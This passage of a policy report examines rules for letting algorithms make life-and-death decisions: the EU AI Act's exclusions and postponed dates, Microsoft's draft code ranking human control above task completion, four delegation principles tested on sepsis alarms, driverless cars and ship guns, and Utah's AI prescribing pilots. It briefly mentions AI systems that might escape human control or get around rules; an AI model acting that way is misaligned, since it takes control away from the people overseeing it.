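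The warning about excessive trust fits the record well, since the Patriot crew in 2003 could have held fire but accepted the software's mistake. But when a sepsis alarm fails to sound, staff have no alert to override, so the duties to test and keep logs probably matter more there.

The Act does not cover most hand-written rules, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people have defined. A script like NHS Pathways would probably not count as AI even in an EU country. For cars, the Act leaves most of the detail to vehicle law.

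The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. But states have only just agreed to start work on an international instrument for autonomous weapons, and it may not be binding.

Even the civilian rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The duties for listed uses, including emergency triage, were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports both dates. Under the 2024 text, systems already in service on the starting date are covered only if their design later changes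 significantly, though systems used by public authorities have later deadlines.

### AI companies' own rules

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for its models. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

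The draft follows earlier promises by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports a plan for "subordinate" and "controllable" systems. Suleyman promised in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) to stop developing any system that might escape human control.

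Such codes are meant for general models that write software or run errands, where stopping is usually harmless. In the cases in this report, it often isn't. Switching off a defibrillator during fibrillation leaves the patient to die, and stopping a ship's gun halfway through an attack lets the next missile through. The Cruise car in San Francisco, by contrast, should have stopped and stayed where it was. A rule that machines must always accept shutdown therefore requires someone to work out which state is safe for each system.

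It also matters who can shut a system down. The American memorandum of June 2026 bars AI suppliers from being able to disable a system the military depends on, so a company's promise of human control may mean control by its military customer.

### Four candidate principles

The declarations and laws draw on four simpler ideas, which give different answers for the same systems:

| Principle | Sepsis alarm | Liver score | Driverless car | Ship's gun against missiles |
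| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never delegate | passes only if staff also check patients without alarms | fails | fails | fails |
| Always keep a human able to override | passes | passes for surgeons, not for patients | fails in the last second | passes on paper |
| Delegate only where tests show fewer deaths | weak evidence | some evidence | clear for injuries, not yet for deaths | no published evidence |
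| Delegate ranking and rescue, but not intentional killing | passes | passes | passes | passes if nobody is on board the target |

**Never delegate.** This principle is the easiest to state and has the worst results outside war. Cars would lose automatic emergency braking as well as driverless operation. Without a score to allocate livers, doctors would go back to choosing transplant patients themselves, which used to make a British patient's chances depend partly on where they lived. Even in war, a warship's crew would have no time to approve each shot at an incoming missile.

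**A human should always be able to override the algorithm.** Most people want this, according to surveys, but overriding can make decisions worse. When clinicians reassessed calls to England's 111 line, they underestimated the urgency of more of the urgent patients than the call handlers following the script had. American organ procurement staff who skipped patients on the lung transplant list were also overriding an algorithm.

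For cars, the principle would require an attentive driver behind every wheel, and Uber's operator in Tempe shows how hard it is to stay attentive. The principle can also be too lenient. The Israeli officers who reportedly glanced at each name Lavender produced could have rejected any of them, so Lavender satisfies the principle, a result few critics of military AI would accept.

**Algorithms should make these decisions only where tests show that they cause fewer deaths than people do.** Because deaths are rare, the tests have to be enormous. Human drivers have about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 20 in 910 million miles. A regulator who wants to be fairly sure that driverless cars are safer could test them over that distance and approve them if they had 12 or fewer fatal crashes. Cars no safer than human drivers would pass only 4% of the time. Even with a test this large,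 cars with half the human rate of fatal crashes would fail about one time in five.

That distance is more than three times what Waymo had driven without a driver by June 2026. A strict version of the principle would be impossible to meet, because the cars would have to drive those miles on the road before being allowed on it. A regulator could judge the cars by serious injuries instead, since they are more common than deaths, but would then be relying on a link between the two that nobody has yet measured for these cars.

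For weapons, the principle would leave a warship undefended until someone ran a trial that no navy would agree to. It would also allow a drone that hunts people, once tests showed that it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, but the Vatican and the Red Cross do not. A count of deaths also doesn't show who bears the risk, so the British liver score could satisfy the principle even if young adults waited longer for transplants.

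**Algorithms may rank people and carry out rescues, but not kill intentionally.** This principle comes closest to what governments already allow and to the Red Cross's position. It would permit automated defibrillators but not drones that decide on their own to kill. But it sets no standard for accuracy, so it would allow Epic's first sepsis model as readily as its second.

The word "intentional" also causes problems. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had mistaken it for a missile, so nobody intended to kill the airmen, and the system would comply with the principle. A ship's gun could fire by itself at a missile but not at a piloted aircraft attacking at the same speed, although American policy allows it to fire at the aircraft too. Someone who programs a car to swerve into one person to save three isn't aiming to kill that person, but many German lawyers think the programmer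 could face a homicide charge.

A government could combine the last two principles, banning machines that hunt people and demanding evidence for everything else. That would deal with the drone and the bad sepsis model. The government would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to start using a system, and how closely people should watch it in the meantime.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

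Utah is trying one answer in a setting with much lower stakes. In October 2026 it began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

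An earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that they check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Under the first account, physicians would check an average of little more than one patient per drug in real time.

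Such reviews can find common errors but not rare ones. If the reviewing physician recognises every serious error, these are the chances of seeing at least one:

| Patients reviewed | If 1 in 100 has a serious error | If 1 in 1,000 does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,250 | almost certain | 71% |

Testing on a hundred patients may be enough for an acne cream, where a mistake usually means a rash, but it would be reckless for a drug that can kill one patient in a thousand. Reviewing decisions afterwards works only if the harm is slow enough to correct, so it could not protect a pedestrian or the crew of a misidentified aircraft.

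Read literally, the UNESCO and Vatican texts would forbid the pilot from the 101st patient on, because from then on no human makes the treatment decision beforehand. They would stop an AI from renewing an acne cream prescription but permit a sepsis alarm that misses two thirds of patients with sepsis. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* describes the state's approach as "doctor, not device", which fits poorly with a programme in which the doctor gradually withdraws.

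In Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called the renewal pilot "a dangerous first step", while Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, considered the task neither especially risky nor impressive. Both may be right, since renewing a blood pressure drug is routine and Steinbrook is worried about what comes next.

Responsibility is less settled than oversight. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether Doctronic would be held responsible for mistakes as a prescribing doctor is, because the courts had not yet had to rule on it. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

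The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets Nolla's terms. The state relaxes certain rules for twelve months and says that this is not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive. The permission then lapses unless the state extends it, whereas hospitals can run a sepsis alarm for years without anyone having to renew the decision.
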